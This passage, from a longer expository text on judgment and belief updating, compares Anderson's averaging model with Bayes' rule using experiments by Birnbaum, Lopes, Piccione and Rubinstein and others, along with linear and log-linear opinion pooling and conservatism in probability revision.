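Both groups showed the set-size effect, and the students with positive initial impressions gave higher ratings, as the theory predicts. But the gap between the groups hardly shrank as the adjectives accumulated, although the theory predicts that it should. Kaplan suggested that the adjectives were redundant, so six of them carried much less than six times the information of one.

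Redundancy doesn't explain why the prediction failed, because the ratings did move. Under the averaging rule, the initial impression's share of the judgment is proportional to the distance remaining between the rating and the adjectives' value. Even if the adjectives were worth the maximum of 70, that distance fell from an average of 13.7 points to 5.4, so the gap should have shrunk by more than half. The students with a more favourable view of people may have put a higher value on each adjective, and more adjectives would not remove that difference. However, the gap was under two points for unfavourable adjectives, so this explanation doesn't fit perfectly either.

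Researchers also dispute how general the set-size effect is. It appears reliably when the same person rates sets of different sizes, but often disappears when each person sees only one size. Some concluded that the effect was an artifact of comparing sets, and others that its absence was the artifact. *The set-size effect in personality impression formation is not an artifact* (1974) points to studies that found the effect when subjects chose between pairs of descriptions, a task to which the usual criticisms of the design do not seem to apply.

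### A credible neighbour

When the items are other people's opinions, credibility fits most naturally into the rule as the weight. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who worked with Anderson and became one of his main critics, tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, reported in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility* (Birnbaum, Wong and Wong, 1976), 50 undergraduates estimated the true value of used cars. They saw each car's blue book value, a standard price for cars of that make, age and mileage, and an estimate from a friend who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving it. The experimenters described three friends: one who had only owned cars, one who had taken some auto shop classes, and an expert mechanic who repaired sports cars as a hobby. All three were supposed to be unbiased, though any of them could miss a fault.

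The main design crossed four blue book values with five estimates and the three friends. When the blue book value was $350 and the friend said $700, the students' average judgment was $449 for the least expert friend, $525 for the next and $592 for the mechanic. The weights that best fitted all the data were 0.145, 0.303 and 0.745 for the friends, in the same order, and 0.255 for the blue book. The mechanic's estimate therefore had about 75 per cent of the total weight and the least expert friend's about 36 per cent. Applied directly to the dollar amounts, these shares predict judgments of $477, $540 and $611 for that car, slightly above the students' averages.

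The more expert the friend, the less the blue book value affected the judgment. The averaging rule predicts this because the friend's weight is also in the denominator, so raising it reduces the blue book's share of the total weight. A rule that multiplied each friend's estimate by that friend's credibility could also explain why the mechanic had more influence, but it would leave the influence of the blue book unchanged.

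In the second experiment, 50 undergraduates rated how much they would like a person whom one or two acquaintances had each described with one adjective. Each acquaintance had known the person for three years or three months, or had met them only once. A given adjective changed the rating less when it was one of a pair than when it was alone, which counts against adding. It also changed the rating less when the other acquaintance had known the person for longer. That counts against an average with fixed shares, in which one source's credibility has no effect on the influence of another. This implies that when a learner has several neighbours, one expert reduces the influence of all the others and of the learner's initial impression.

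Some experiments on credibility cannot separate these rules. Robert Wyer had argued against averaging because judgments usually became more extreme when the source of the milder information became more credible. Birnbaum and colleagues gave an example in which averaging predicts the same result. Suppose an initial impression has a value of 11 and a weight of 2, and two items have values of 15 and 18 and a weight of 1 each, so the judgment is 13.75. Doubling the weight of the milder item raises the judgment to 14, because that item is still more extreme than the initial impression.

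The averaging rule was wrong in one way in both experiments, because an item had less influence when the other item was unfavourable. When a friend said that a car with a blue book value of $650 was worth only $300, the students estimated a lower value than the rule predicted, as if they imagined the friend had found a major defect.

### When the company changes the weight

Birnbaum had already found the same error in moral judgments. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), students rated pairs of bad acts, such as pocketing a tip left for a waitress and poisoning a neighbour's dog. The predictions of an average with constant weights had correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 with the mean ratings in two experiments, but Birnbaum pointed out that any model in which a worse act makes the pair worse will correlate highly with the ratings. The lines were not parallel, and for 85 of the 100 students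 in the first experiment they diverged in the same way, with one act mattering less when the other was a serious wrong.

One defence of constant weights is that the students ran out of room at the bottom of the scale. Birnbaum tested this by removing the two worst acts from the analysis, relabelling the scale to leave more room for serious wrongs, and rescaling the ratings mathematically. The lines still diverged. Rescaling did make the lines parallel for ratings of likeableness, which Birnbaum examined in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (1974), so he ran further experiments to test whether the rating scale or the integration rule caused the divergence. His later study with Wong and Wong cites that work as evidence that the rating scale did not cause it.

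Another reply within Anderson's theory is to let an act's weight depend on how bad it is. Serious wrongs may be more informative because they are rarer. The right half of the earlier table shows that extra weight for unfavourable items makes the lines diverge even though subjects are still averaging. This reply keeps the averaging rule but gives up constant weights, which makes the theory much more flexible because every item now has its own weight as well as its own value. Huang notes that averaging with unequal weights can account for any departure from parallelism, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the rule than parallel lines would have been.

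Birnbaum compared his own model with a restricted version of this reply, in which weight changes linearly with value. His model shifts the judgment towards the worse act by an amount that depends on how far apart the two acts are. The models did equally well in the first experiment, but Birnbaum's did better in the second.

A more serious challenge is that an estimate's weight can depend on the other estimates presented with it. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found that weight depended mainly on the source's expertise, but also on the other estimates. People who took a buyer's point of view gave more weight to the lower estimate, and those who took the seller's gave more weight to the higher one. Anderson could say that a person's goals affect valuation, so buyers and sellers weigh the same information differently. But if an estimate of $500 has one weight beside $400 and another beside $600,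 the person can't have settled its weight before looking at the other estimate.

Anderson had evidence that the values of items stay constant. When people read three traits of an imaginary person and then rate one of the traits separately, they rate it more favourably if the other two were favourable. Anderson proposed that the trait keeps its meaning and that people blend its value with their overall impression of the person. He asked some subjects to write a paragraph about the person first, which should have given the meanings more opportunity to change, but the effect was no larger.

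Anderson gave a similar account of why early adjectives in a list often influence an impression more than later ones. If the first adjectives changed the meaning of the later ones, a memory test should make no difference. But when subjects knew they would have to recall the adjectives, the advantage of the early ones disappeared and sometimes reversed. He concluded that attention normally fades through the list, which reduces the weight of later adjectives but doesn't change their values. These experiments are good evidence against changes in meaning, but they don't address the objection that the weights depend on the other items.

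Huang tested whether a message loses weight or changes value when it seems far from the reader's own view. In an experiment with 448 online workers, messages recommended sentences of different lengths. Huang also varied the upper limit readers had in mind, so that the same recommendation could seem more or less extreme. The results fitted a model in which a recommendation that seems distant loses weight but keeps its value. This supports Anderson's account of values, but it also means that an opinion's weight depends on the reader.

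Discounting distant opinions can greatly affect learning from peers. Suppose a learner at 0 gives a peer's opinion the same weight as their own when the two seem identical, and the weight falls exponentially as the peer's opinion seems further away. At one rate of decline, an opinion at 10 moves the learner to 3.8, an opinion at 30 moves them to 5.5 and an opinion at 60 moves them to 2.8. A neighbour who wants to persuade this learner would do better to argue for 30 than for 60.

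### Separating weight from value

Even if weights are constant, a researcher can't infer them from a single judgment. Suppose someone's initial impression is neutral, with a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and their judgment moves to 13 after they hear one report. A report with a value of 16 and a weight of 1 would produce exactly that judgment, but so would one with a value of 19 and a weight of a half.

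Anderson solved this by varying the number of items as well as their content. Two reports worth 16 with a weight of 1 each would take the judgment to 14, while two reports worth 19 with a weight of a half each would take it to 14.5. Birnbaum and his co-authors included single adjectives as well as pairs for a related reason, since pairs alone could not have distinguished adding from averaging with fixed shares. The unit of weight is still arbitrary because only the ratios matter, so an experimenter can learn that one neighbour has three times the weight of another, but not that the neighbour has a weight of 3.

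Even after the problem was solved in principle, the estimates still weren't reliable, because ratings are noisy and a small error in them can lead to a large error in a weight. When Zalinski (1987) took up the problem in *Parameter estimation for the averaging model of information integration theory*, the model had been in use for about twenty years, but nobody had completed a study comparing ways of estimating its weights and values. Weights published before then deserve some caution, particularly where the experiment did not vary the number of items.

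### From one number to a belief distribution

Anderson's rule yields one number for each judgment, which is enough for the price of a car but not for a belief distribution. The theory doesn't specify how to average two distributions, and there are at least three ways to extend it to distributions.

The three kinds of bag again hold 70, 50 or 30 red chips in a hundred. The learner thinks the red bag is the most probable, and Ann thinks the blue bag is. Their opinions each have half the total weight.

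| | Red bag (70 red chips) | Mixed bag (50) | Blue bag (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ann | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.355 | 0.270 | 0.375 |
| Average of the log probabilities, rescaled | 0.155 | 0.499 | 0.346 |

The simplest extension is to average the best guesses. The learner's guess is 70 red chips and Ann's is 30, so the average is 50, which matches the mixed bag. This method is the closest to Anderson's own experiments, but it ignores how sure each person was. It also works only for answers on a numerical scale, so it cannot be used when two people name different suspects in a murder.

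Another option is to apply the rule to each probability separately, which is linear pooling. This makes the blue bag the most probable, with the red bag close behind, although Ann had almost ruled out the red bag. Psychologists such as James Shanteau have applied Anderson's rule to ratings of a single probability, and linear pooling extends this to the full set. The extension works only if a person's weight is the same for every hypothesis. Suppose the learner gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Ann gives 0.5 to each, and any probability below 0.5 has double weight, much as serious wrongs had extra weight in Birnbaum's experiments. The averages are then 0.7 and about 0.23, which don't add up to one.

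The remaining option, log-linear pooling with weights that add up to one, is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale. This makes the mixed bag the most probable, at about 50 per cent, because it is the only one that neither person thought very unlikely. If either person gives an answer a probability of zero, log-linear pooling rules it out, whereas linear pooling can still give it some probability if the other person did.

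Functional measurement could help decide which of these extensions describes people better. Someone who gives equal weight to reports of 0.5 and 0.9 should answer 0.7 if they average probabilities and 0.75 if they average log odds. In a full factorial design, plotting the answers as probabilities would produce parallel lines if people average probabilities with constant weights, and plotting them as log odds would do so if people average log odds. Lines that are not parallel would still be ambiguous, however, because unequal weights or a distorted response scale can also produce them.

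Some psychologists have represented items as distributions. Birnbaum proposed that each act in a pair suggests a range of possible values, and that people judge the pair by the region where the two ranges overlap. If both ranges follow bell curves and the judgment is the point where their product is highest, the judgment is a weighted average in which the narrower curve counts more. The same formula describes the mean of a Bayesian posterior. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the curve's spread, although Birnbaum's paper gives the spread itself. In *Distributional Theories of Impression Formation*, Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) asked subjects how probable it was that a person described by certain adjectives would have each of various degrees of likeableness. Their theories explain why unfavourable information often overrides favourable information.

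These theories describe how people judge a person from adjectives or acts. They do not specify how a learner should combine their own belief distribution with a neighbour's. Linear and log-linear pooling of whole distributions extend Anderson's theory. If people in an experiment did not follow one of these pooling rules, that would be evidence against the extension but would not refute his account of single judgments.

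## Where the two rules agree and where they differ

Bayes' rule multiplies and Anderson's rule averages, but for one common kind of question they give exactly the same answer.

### The same best guess

Suppose a learner wants to know what proportion of the chips in a bag are red. She thinks any proportion is possible but leans mildly towards an even mix. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a beta distribution, a curve over the proportions from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, interpret these numbers as counts of imaginary observations, so someone with a Beta(2,2) prior reasons as if they had already seen two red chips and two blue ones.

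The learner draws eight chips, putting each one back, and six are red. Bayes' rule adds the real chips to the imaginary ones, which makes eight reds and four blues. Her posterior is Beta(8,4), with a mean of 8/12, or 0.667. That is her best estimate of the proportion of red chips and her probability that the next chip will be red.

Under the averaging rule, her initial impression has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 4. Each red chip has a value of 1, each blue chip has a value of 0, and each chip has a weight of 1, so the eight items average 0.75:

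R = (4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.75) / (4 + 8) = 0.667

The two rules match because the posterior mean is a weighted average. With a Beta(a,b) prior and r reds in n draws, it is (a + r) / (a + b + n), which is the averaging rule with an initial impression of weight a + b and n items of weight 1. The rules also agree after each draw. A ninth chip, for example, would move either judgment a thirteenth of the way towards the chip's value.

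If an experimenter records only best guesses in this task, any result that fits Bayes' rule also fits averaging. Some results fit averaging but not Bayes' rule, because Bayes' rule fixes the relative weights of the samples. A sample of 100 chips must count ten times as much as a sample of 10. Anderson's theory lets people weight the samples as they like, so a subject who counted them equally would be averaging but not following Bayes' rule.

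The weights matter when the evidence comes from other people. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10, so both put the chance of heads at 0.3. If the next five tosses all land heads, the observed proportion rises to 0.33 for Ahmed and 0.53 for Beatrice. A listener who hears only "0.3" from each of them doesn't know how firmly to hold the combined opinion. Together they have seen 33 heads in 110 tosses if they watched different tosses, but they have less evidence if they watched some of the same ones.

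### The same mean with different spreads

The rules differ when the learner reports a whole belief distribution. Suppose the learner's belief about the distance to a town is a bell curve with a mean of 40 kilometres and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 kilometres). Ann's belief has the same variance and a mean of 60 kilometres. Their evidence is independent, and neither had any idea of the distance beforehand, so they have no shared prior to divide out.

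| | Mean | Variance | Central 95 per cent of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 40 | 100 | 20 to 60 |
| Ann alone | 60 | 100 | 40 to 80 |
| Bayes' rule | 50 | 50 | 36 to 64 |
| Log-linear pooling, equal weights | 50 | 100 | 30 to 70 |
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 50 | 200 | 24 to 76 |

All three methods of combining the beliefs give a best guess of 50, but their variances differ. Bayes' rule adds the precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), so 1/100 plus 1/100 makes 1/50, and the variance falls to 50. Log-linear pooling averages the precisions, which leaves the variance at 100. Linear pooling raises the variance by 100, to 200, because each person's mean lies 10 kilometres from the combined mean.

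Only the last of these variances depends on the gap between the opinions. If Ann had said 140 kilometres, the variance would still be 50 under Bayes' rule, but it would be 2,600 under linear pooling. It seems odd that a Bayesian learner becomes more confident after hearing an opinion so far from her own. She does so because she assumes that Ann is certainly competent, but a Bayesian learner can drop that assumption. *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models* (Martins, 2018) describes a learner who allows for some chance that her neighbour knows nothing, in which case the neighbour's number could be anything. The further that number is from her own, the more she favours this explanation, so very distant opinions hardly change her opinion.

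Suppose that after hearing "60", the learner thinks Ann is equally likely to be informed or clueless. Her mean moves only to 45, and her variance stays at 100. Someone whose uncertainty doesn't shrink after a disagreement may therefore still be following Bayes' rule.

### Two neighbours at 70 per cent

The two rules give different best guesses when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In the earlier example of two bags with 70 or 30 red chips in a hundred, suppose the learner starts from even odds, and Ann and Ben, who drew separate chips, each report a probability of 0.7 for the red bag. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds, which gives a probability of 0.845. The averaging rule, with an equally weighted initial impression of 0.5, gives (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.633.

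Cleo, who has drawn one red chip and one blue, then reports 0.5. Her draws have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the Bayesian learner stays at 0.845. The averaging learner drops to 0.6 because Cleo's 0.5 is added to the average as a fourth item.

Averaging on the log-odds scale would hardly change this. The learner would reach 0.638 after Ann and Ben, and 0.604 after Cleo. The rules differ because Bayes' rule only adds up the log likelihood ratios, while an averaging rule also divides the sum by the total weight. A neutral report adds nothing to the sum but increases the total weight, so it pulls the average toward neutral.

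This also explains why the rules agree about proportions. Each sample of chips is an estimate of the same proportion, so more samples should bring the learner closer to it. A report of 0.7 for the red bag is a probability that the bag is the red one, rather than an estimate of a quantity near 0.7. The bag either is the red one or isn't, so more evidence should push the learner towards 0 or 1. Someone who understood "how probable is it that this is the red bag?" as "how red is this bag?" would have good reason to average.

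### Predictions that separate the rules

Suppose two spectators watch a horse race and each is initially 80 per cent sure that the same horse won. Easwaran and colleagues argue that both should become more confident when they learn each other's opinion, an effect they call synergy. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.94, while averaging the two opinions leaves it at 0.8. Their argument assumes only that a spectator is more likely to say "0.8" when the horse won than when it lost. Hearing "0.8" is then evidence that the horse won, so it should raise a listener's probability even if the listener was already at 0.8.

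Checking whether people end up beyond the most extreme opinion they heard can help distinguish the two rules, but the subjective scale values in Anderson's theory weaken this test. A learner might hear "0.7" as strong support and give it a value of 0.95. Two such reports would take her from 0.5 to 0.8, beyond either stated number, even though she is averaging. An experimenter can rule this out by adding more sources that agree. Under Bayes' rule, each one adds the same amount to the log odds, and ten independent reports of 0.7 bring the probability to 0.9998. Under averaging, the judgment never passes the value the learner gives to a single report.

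Neutral evidence provides a stricter test because the direction of the change is enough to distinguish the two rules. Bayes' rule predicts that the learner's belief will stay the same, while averaging predicts that it will move towards the middle. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how strongly the learner values the other reports. The evidence must be neutral, though, and a report of 0.5 from someone who started at 0.3 is not neutral.

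Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, derived the more surprising prediction that, under averaging, weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower a learner's belief in it when it follows strong evidence for the same hypothesis. Suppose the learner sees a sample of seven reds and one blue, then another of five reds and three blues. Both samples favour the red bag, so under Bayes' rule her probability for that bag should rise to 0.994 and then to 0.999. If she instead averages the proportions of red chips with an equally weighted initial impression of 0.5, her estimate rises to 0.69 after the first sample and then falls to 0.67. With the samples in the opposite order, both rules predict two increases.

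Lopes explains the error by suggesting that people compare the new item with their current judgment and adjust the judgment part of the way towards it. Their answers then behave like averages, although they never have to calculate one. Whether a new item raises or lowers the judgment depends on where the judgment already is. After a report of 0.8, an averaging learner with an equally weighted initial impression of 0.5 has reached only 0.65, so a weaker report of 0.7 still raises her judgment. An experimenter therefore has to choose a second item that lies below the subject's first answer.

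Order effects are less useful for separating the theories, because neither rule predicts them as long as an averaging learner keeps track of the total weight. Order matters if she instead gives each new opinion a fixed share of the weight. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone at 0.3 who meets peers at 0.5 and 0.8 and splits the difference each time. She ends at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.8 last, and at 0.525 if she meets that peer first. The average of all three opinions is 0.533. Order effects do fit Lopes's process, in which adjustments that are too small give early items more influence and adjustments that are too large give late items more.

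Confidence is easiest to test when people agree. If Ann's bell curve is identical to the learner's, linear pooling and log-linear pooling with weights that add up to one both leave the learner's belief distribution unchanged. Bayes' rule halves the variance if their evidence is independent. An experimenter can ask for a range as well as a best guess and see whether the range narrows. Anderson's own theory doesn't predict the range, only how far the next report will move the learner.

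### Two positive tests for a rare trait

The rules differ most when the hypothesis starts out improbable. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) pose this problem in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*. One per cent of newborns have a certain genetic trait. Among newborns who test positive on test A, 70 per cent have the trait, and among those who test positive on test B, 20 per cent do. The tests are independent among newborns with the trait and among those without it. How probable is the trait in a newborn who tests positive on both?

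The answer is 98.3 per cent. The low figure for test B is misleading because it includes the base rate. A positive result on B raises the probability from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, which takes a likelihood ratio of almost 25. For test A the ratio is 231. Multiplying both ratios by the prior odds of 1/99 gives odds of about 58 to 1. In general, if s is the base rate and φ₁ and φ₂ are the probabilities of the trait after each test alone:

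posterior odds = (1 − s)/s × φ₁/(1 − φ₁) × φ₂/(1 − φ₂)

Hypothetical counts make the result easier to understand. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 newborns have the trait, that A identifies 700 of these and wrongly flags 300 others, and that B identifies 500 and wrongly flags 2,000. About 350 of the newborns with the trait will test positive on both. Only about six of the 99,000 without it will, because two independent mistakes rarely happen to the same child. So 350 of the roughly 356 newborns who test positive on both have the trait.

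The answer depends largely on the assumption that A's errors are independent of B's. If all 300 newborns whom A wrongly flags were also among the 2,000 whom B wrongly flags, the answer would be 54 per cent. A learner with two neighbours is likewise uncertain whether both could have made the same mistake.

The theories also differ in their predictions about the base rate. If the two test figures stay the same, the formula gives a higher answer when the base rate is lower, because each test must then have been stronger to reach its figure. The answer is 70 per cent with a base rate of 20 per cent, 84 per cent with 10 per cent and 98.3 per cent with 1 per cent. An averaging learner whose initial impression is the base rate gives a lower answer when the base rate is lower. With equal weights, she answers 37 per cent when the base rate is 20 per cent and 30 per cent when it is 1 per cent.

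Piccione and Rubinstein, who also model a society in which everyone averages, put versions of the question to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia. Most versions gave the base rate only as "a very small proportion", so the researchers counted any answer of at least 91 per cent as correct for tests of 70 and 20 per cent. That is the right answer if the base rate is 5 per cent, and lower base rates give higher answers. These are the results for the 93 students who answered the question about newborns:

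| Answer | How to get it from 70 and 20 per cent | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 14 per cent | Multiply the two figures | 14% |
| 45 per cent | Average them | 20% |
| 70 per cent | Take the higher one | 14% |
| Above 70 per cent | Various, including the correct method | 20% |
| Anything else | | 32% |

Only 3 per cent of the students answered correctly. Another 4 per cent answered 76 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs if their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. When the researchers changed the story to undergraduates going on to graduate school, 27 per cent averaged and 1 per cent answered correctly.

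A different group of 92 students judged two newborns at once. Alice tested positive on tests of 70 and 20 per cent, and Bob on tests of 50 and 40 per cent. The average is 45 per cent for each child, and 30 per cent of the students gave the average for both. The correct answer is slightly higher for Bob than for Alice, but nobody gave the correct answers.

In another version, the base rate was 20 per cent. A positive result on test B then leaves the probability unchanged, so the right answer is 70 per cent. Seventeen per cent of the students gave that answer, though some may simply have picked the higher figure, and 9 per cent gave the average.

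These answers are strong evidence that people don't apply Bayes' rule to this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence for averaging. Averaging was the most common single formula for the newborns but accounted for only a fifth of the answers. The students had no financial reason to be accurate and typically spent about two minutes on the question. Those who answered 45 per cent also left out the base rate, which in Anderson's terms gives the initial impression no weight. An average that included the base rate would have fallen into the "anything else" row.

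### Can averaging ever be the right way to condition?

Even if people do average, they might be justified in doing so. Philosophers have asked whether a learner who follows Bayes' rule could ever arrive at a weighted average of other people's probabilities. The case against it rests on three premises:

- The learner conditions on what she hears, which means that her new probability is the one she already assigned to the hypothesis given those reports.
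- Ann and Ben each share the learner's prior, know everything she knows and have some further evidence of their own.
- The learner gives Ann and Ben fixed positive weights that don't depend on what they say.

Suppose Ann and Ben have each drawn one chip from the bag and the learner has drawn none. Ann speaks first and says 0.7. The learner should adopt that figure, since she would have reached it herself if she had seen Ann's chip. Before Ben speaks, the learner can calculate that he will say 0.7 with probability 0.58 and 0.3 with probability 0.42.

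If she follows Bayes' rule, Ben's report will either raise her probability to 0.845 or return it to 0.5. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly 0.7, her current probability, so she has no reason to expect a change in either direction. If she instead plans to average Ann's figure with Ben's, she will end at 0.7 or 0.5, and her expected probability is 0.616. She then expects Ben's report to make her less confident on average, but she hasn't lowered her confidence now. This can't happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule, because their current probability always equals the average they expect to hold later.

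Choosing different fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. The learner's expectation would stay at Ann's figure only if Ben's expected report equaled Ann's report, whatever she said. By the same reasoning, Ann's expected report would have to equal Ben's. Both can be true only if Ann and Ben always give the same report. In the example, Ben's expected report after Ann says 0.7 is only 0.53, because his chip might easily be blue. Giving some weight to the learner's own prior makes the problem worse, since Ben's report would then have to be more extreme than Ann's on average.

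If the weights can vary freely with the reports, contrary to the third premise, a weighted average can produce any number between the lowest and highest report. It still can't produce 0.845 from two reports of 0.7 unless the prior has a negative weight.

Rejecting the second premise is more promising. If Ann, Ben and the learner have all seen the same chips and disagree only about what the chips show, Ben has no evidence to add, so the argument doesn't apply. Many philosophers who write about disagreement have this situation in mind when they defend the "equal weight view", according to which people should treat a peer's opinion exactly like their own. Easwaran and colleagues point out that equal treatment requires only that the result stay the same if the two people swap opinions, which is true of multiplying their odds as well as of averaging.

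A learner who has no likelihoods for a stranger's opinion can't condition on it, so she needs a shortcut. Easwaran and colleagues accept this but want the shortcut to match what conditioning would give for *some* possible set of likelihoods. Averaging often fails even that requirement. The philosopher Steele also concludes that a workable method of updating on testimony excludes linear averaging, at least in its standard form.

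Predictions about a repeatable event come close to being an exception. Suppose Ann, Ben and the learner share the Beta(2,2) prior about the proportion of red chips, and Ann and Ben each see six reds in eight draws of their own. Each gives the next chip a probability of 0.667 of being red. Together they have seen 12 reds in 16 draws, so the learner should say 14/20, or 0.7. She can write this as a weighted average, but only with a negative weight for the shared prior:

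(12 × 0.667 + 12 × 0.667 − 4 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.7

The negative term removes the duplicate set of four imaginary chips, which Ann and Ben both included. The example at the beginning of this section needed no such correction because its items were raw chips, not beliefs that already contained a prior. The correction becomes negligible as the samples grow. If Ann and Ben had each seen 600 reds in 800 draws, the plain average of their opinions would be 0.7488 and the correct answer would be 0.7494.

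Averaging therefore approximates Bayesian updating well when neighbours predict something that each has observed many times, but poorly when they hold separate clues about a single fact.

### What each kind of pooling preserves

A related dispute concerns groups that need one probability to act on. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) describe a company board considering two factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the board gives the anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and the balloon factory one third. The other half gives the anvil factory one third and the balloon factory two thirds. Every member thinks the two outcomes are independent, and the board acts on the average of its members' probabilities.

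A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Each member gives this a probability of 5/9, so the bet looks worth about $20,560 and the board buys it. A year later the anvil factory fails. On average, the members give the balloon factory a probability of one half of failing too, so the board spends $18,000 on a second bet that pays $37,000 if it does. The board has now spent $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker could have secured the same $1,000 profit by selling the board a bet that the balloon factory would succeed too.

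The board loses because the order of averaging and conditioning changes the result. If the board averages first and then conditions on the anvil factory's failure, the balloon factory's chance of success is 5/9. If the members condition first and the board then averages, the chance is 1/2. Averaging also makes the factories look related, though no member thinks they are. Under the averaged probabilities, the chance that both succeed is 2/9, but it would be 1/4 if the outcomes were independent.

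Log-linear pooling with equal weights avoids this problem. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, and the balloon factory's chance of success is one half both before and after the news about anvils. But the board then puts the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at one half and turns down the first bet, although every member thinks it is a good one. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can always commute with conditioning, treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike and adopt every probability on which the members agree.

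The agreement on 5/9 may not be worth much, since the two halves of the board reach it from opposite opinions about both factories, but linear pooling preserves it anyway. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain that when there are more than two possible answers, linear pooling is the only method that meets two conditions. The group's probability for an event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group must adopt any belief distribution that all members share. Linear pooling also prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But it can't give a member more weight on the topics she knows best, because the resulting probabilities might not add up to 1.

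The table compares the methods when at least two members have positive weight. Multiplying is log-linear pooling in which every weight is 1.

| | Linear pooling | Log-linear pooling, weights add up to one | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a belief distribution that all members share | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Keeps a probability that all members give to one event | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
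| Counts evidence that everyone receives exactly once | No | Yes | No |
| Counts evidence that only one member receives in full | No | No | Yes |
| Rules out an answer if one member gives it zero | No | Yes | Yes |

The two rows about evidence follow from the exponents. When every member sees the same red chip, its likelihood enters each of their belief distributions, and log-linear pooling raises it to the sum of their weights. The chip counts once if the weights add up to 1, and five times if five members each have a weight of 1. When only Ann sees the chip, pooling raises its likelihood to Ann's weight alone, so it counts in full only if that weight is 1. Evidence that only eliminates some answers has likelihoods of 0 or 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power.

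Dietrich and List conclude that log-linear pooling with weights adding up to one suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. They conclude that multiplying people's probabilities suits those with separate private information, once the group has corrected for their shared prior. They think linear pooling may be a fair procedure but is not justified as a way of using evidence. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich distinguishes six kinds of information a group might learn from, according to who receives it and whether the group has probabilities for it, and finds that standard averaging fails for all six.

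Some statisticians still favour linear pooling. Evans and Guo (2022) do so in *Combining Evidence* because, unlike other rules, it preserves a consensus about what the evidence shows. But they want to combine several statistical analyses, and a method that preserves what analysts agree on may not be the right way for one person to learn from another.

Most neighbours share some evidence and hold some privately, so neither log-linear pooling with weights that add up to one nor multiplying their probabilities is right for them. Dietrich and List note that such cases need a more complicated rule that accounts for which members share which information. Babic and colleagues prefer to combine the evidence itself wherever people can compare what they have seen, because the same probabilities can come from very different amounts of evidence.

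## Experiments on people revising probabilities alone

Psychologists first compared people's judgements with Bayes' rule in experiments where subjects saw the evidence themselves and worked alone. When someone draws 12 chips from one of the two 70/30 bags and gets eight reds and four blues, most people put the probability of the red bag at 70 or 80 per cent, but the correct answer is 97 per cent. Edwards's group set out to explain this conservatism.

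### How far people fall short

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, pooled results from 16 papers in which subjects saw a whole sample at once and judged which of two hypotheses it supported. For the problems with even priors, he plotted the subjects' log odds against the correct log odds. Subjects who followed Bayes' rule would produce a slope of 1. The actual slope was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid subjects for accuracy. At a slope of 0.38, subjects given evidence that justifies odds of 30 to 1 would arrive at odds of only about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 0.78.

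The shortfall grows with the size of the sample. After a single chip, subjects' log odds averaged 70 per cent of the correct value, and 86 per cent when they were paid. In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed a much larger shortfall with larger samples, using two decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried one mark, and two thirds in the other carried a different mark. Subjects were asked how probable it was that a sample came from the first deck if two thirds of its cards carried that deck's more common mark. For samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, the correct answers are 80, 94 and 99.9999 per cent, but the median answers were 68, 70 and 70 per cent.

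These answers are close to the proportion of matching cards, which was the same in all three samples. In most experiments, people's answers also depend somewhat on sample size. Benjamin estimated how strongly each factor affected the answers. The coefficient was 0.85 for the proportion and 0.41 for the sample size, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1 for both.

### Three explanations of conservatism

People may underestimate how strongly a sample supports a hypothesis. They may judge each sample correctly but combine the samples badly. Or they may hold suitably strong beliefs but avoid giving extreme answers.

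Two small experiments from 1968 support the idea that people misjudge the evidence. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how often each possible sample of three, five or eight chips would turn up. For the larger samples, the students spread their estimates too evenly and so overestimated how common unusual samples are. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the students' own estimates, the results closely matched the conclusions the students had drawn from the same samples. Wheeler and Beach found the same match with 17 subjects who placed bets. But misjudged evidence does not easily explain why people revise too little even after drawing a single chip, since someone who knows that 70 of the 100 chips are red presumably knows that the chance of drawing a red one is 70 per cent.

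Avoidance of extreme answers would explain that. DuCharme found in 1970 that answers followed Bayes' rule closely when the correct odds were moderate, and fell short only when the correct odds were more extreme. However, a person who only tones down extreme answers should give the same answer whenever the correct answer is the same. Griffin and Tversky asked people to judge between two hypotheses, under which either 60 or 40 per cent of the draws would be of one type. Samples with 3 of that type out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17 all have a surplus of three, so each justifies a probability of 77 per cent for the 60 per cent hypothesis. The median answers were less extreme for the larger samples.

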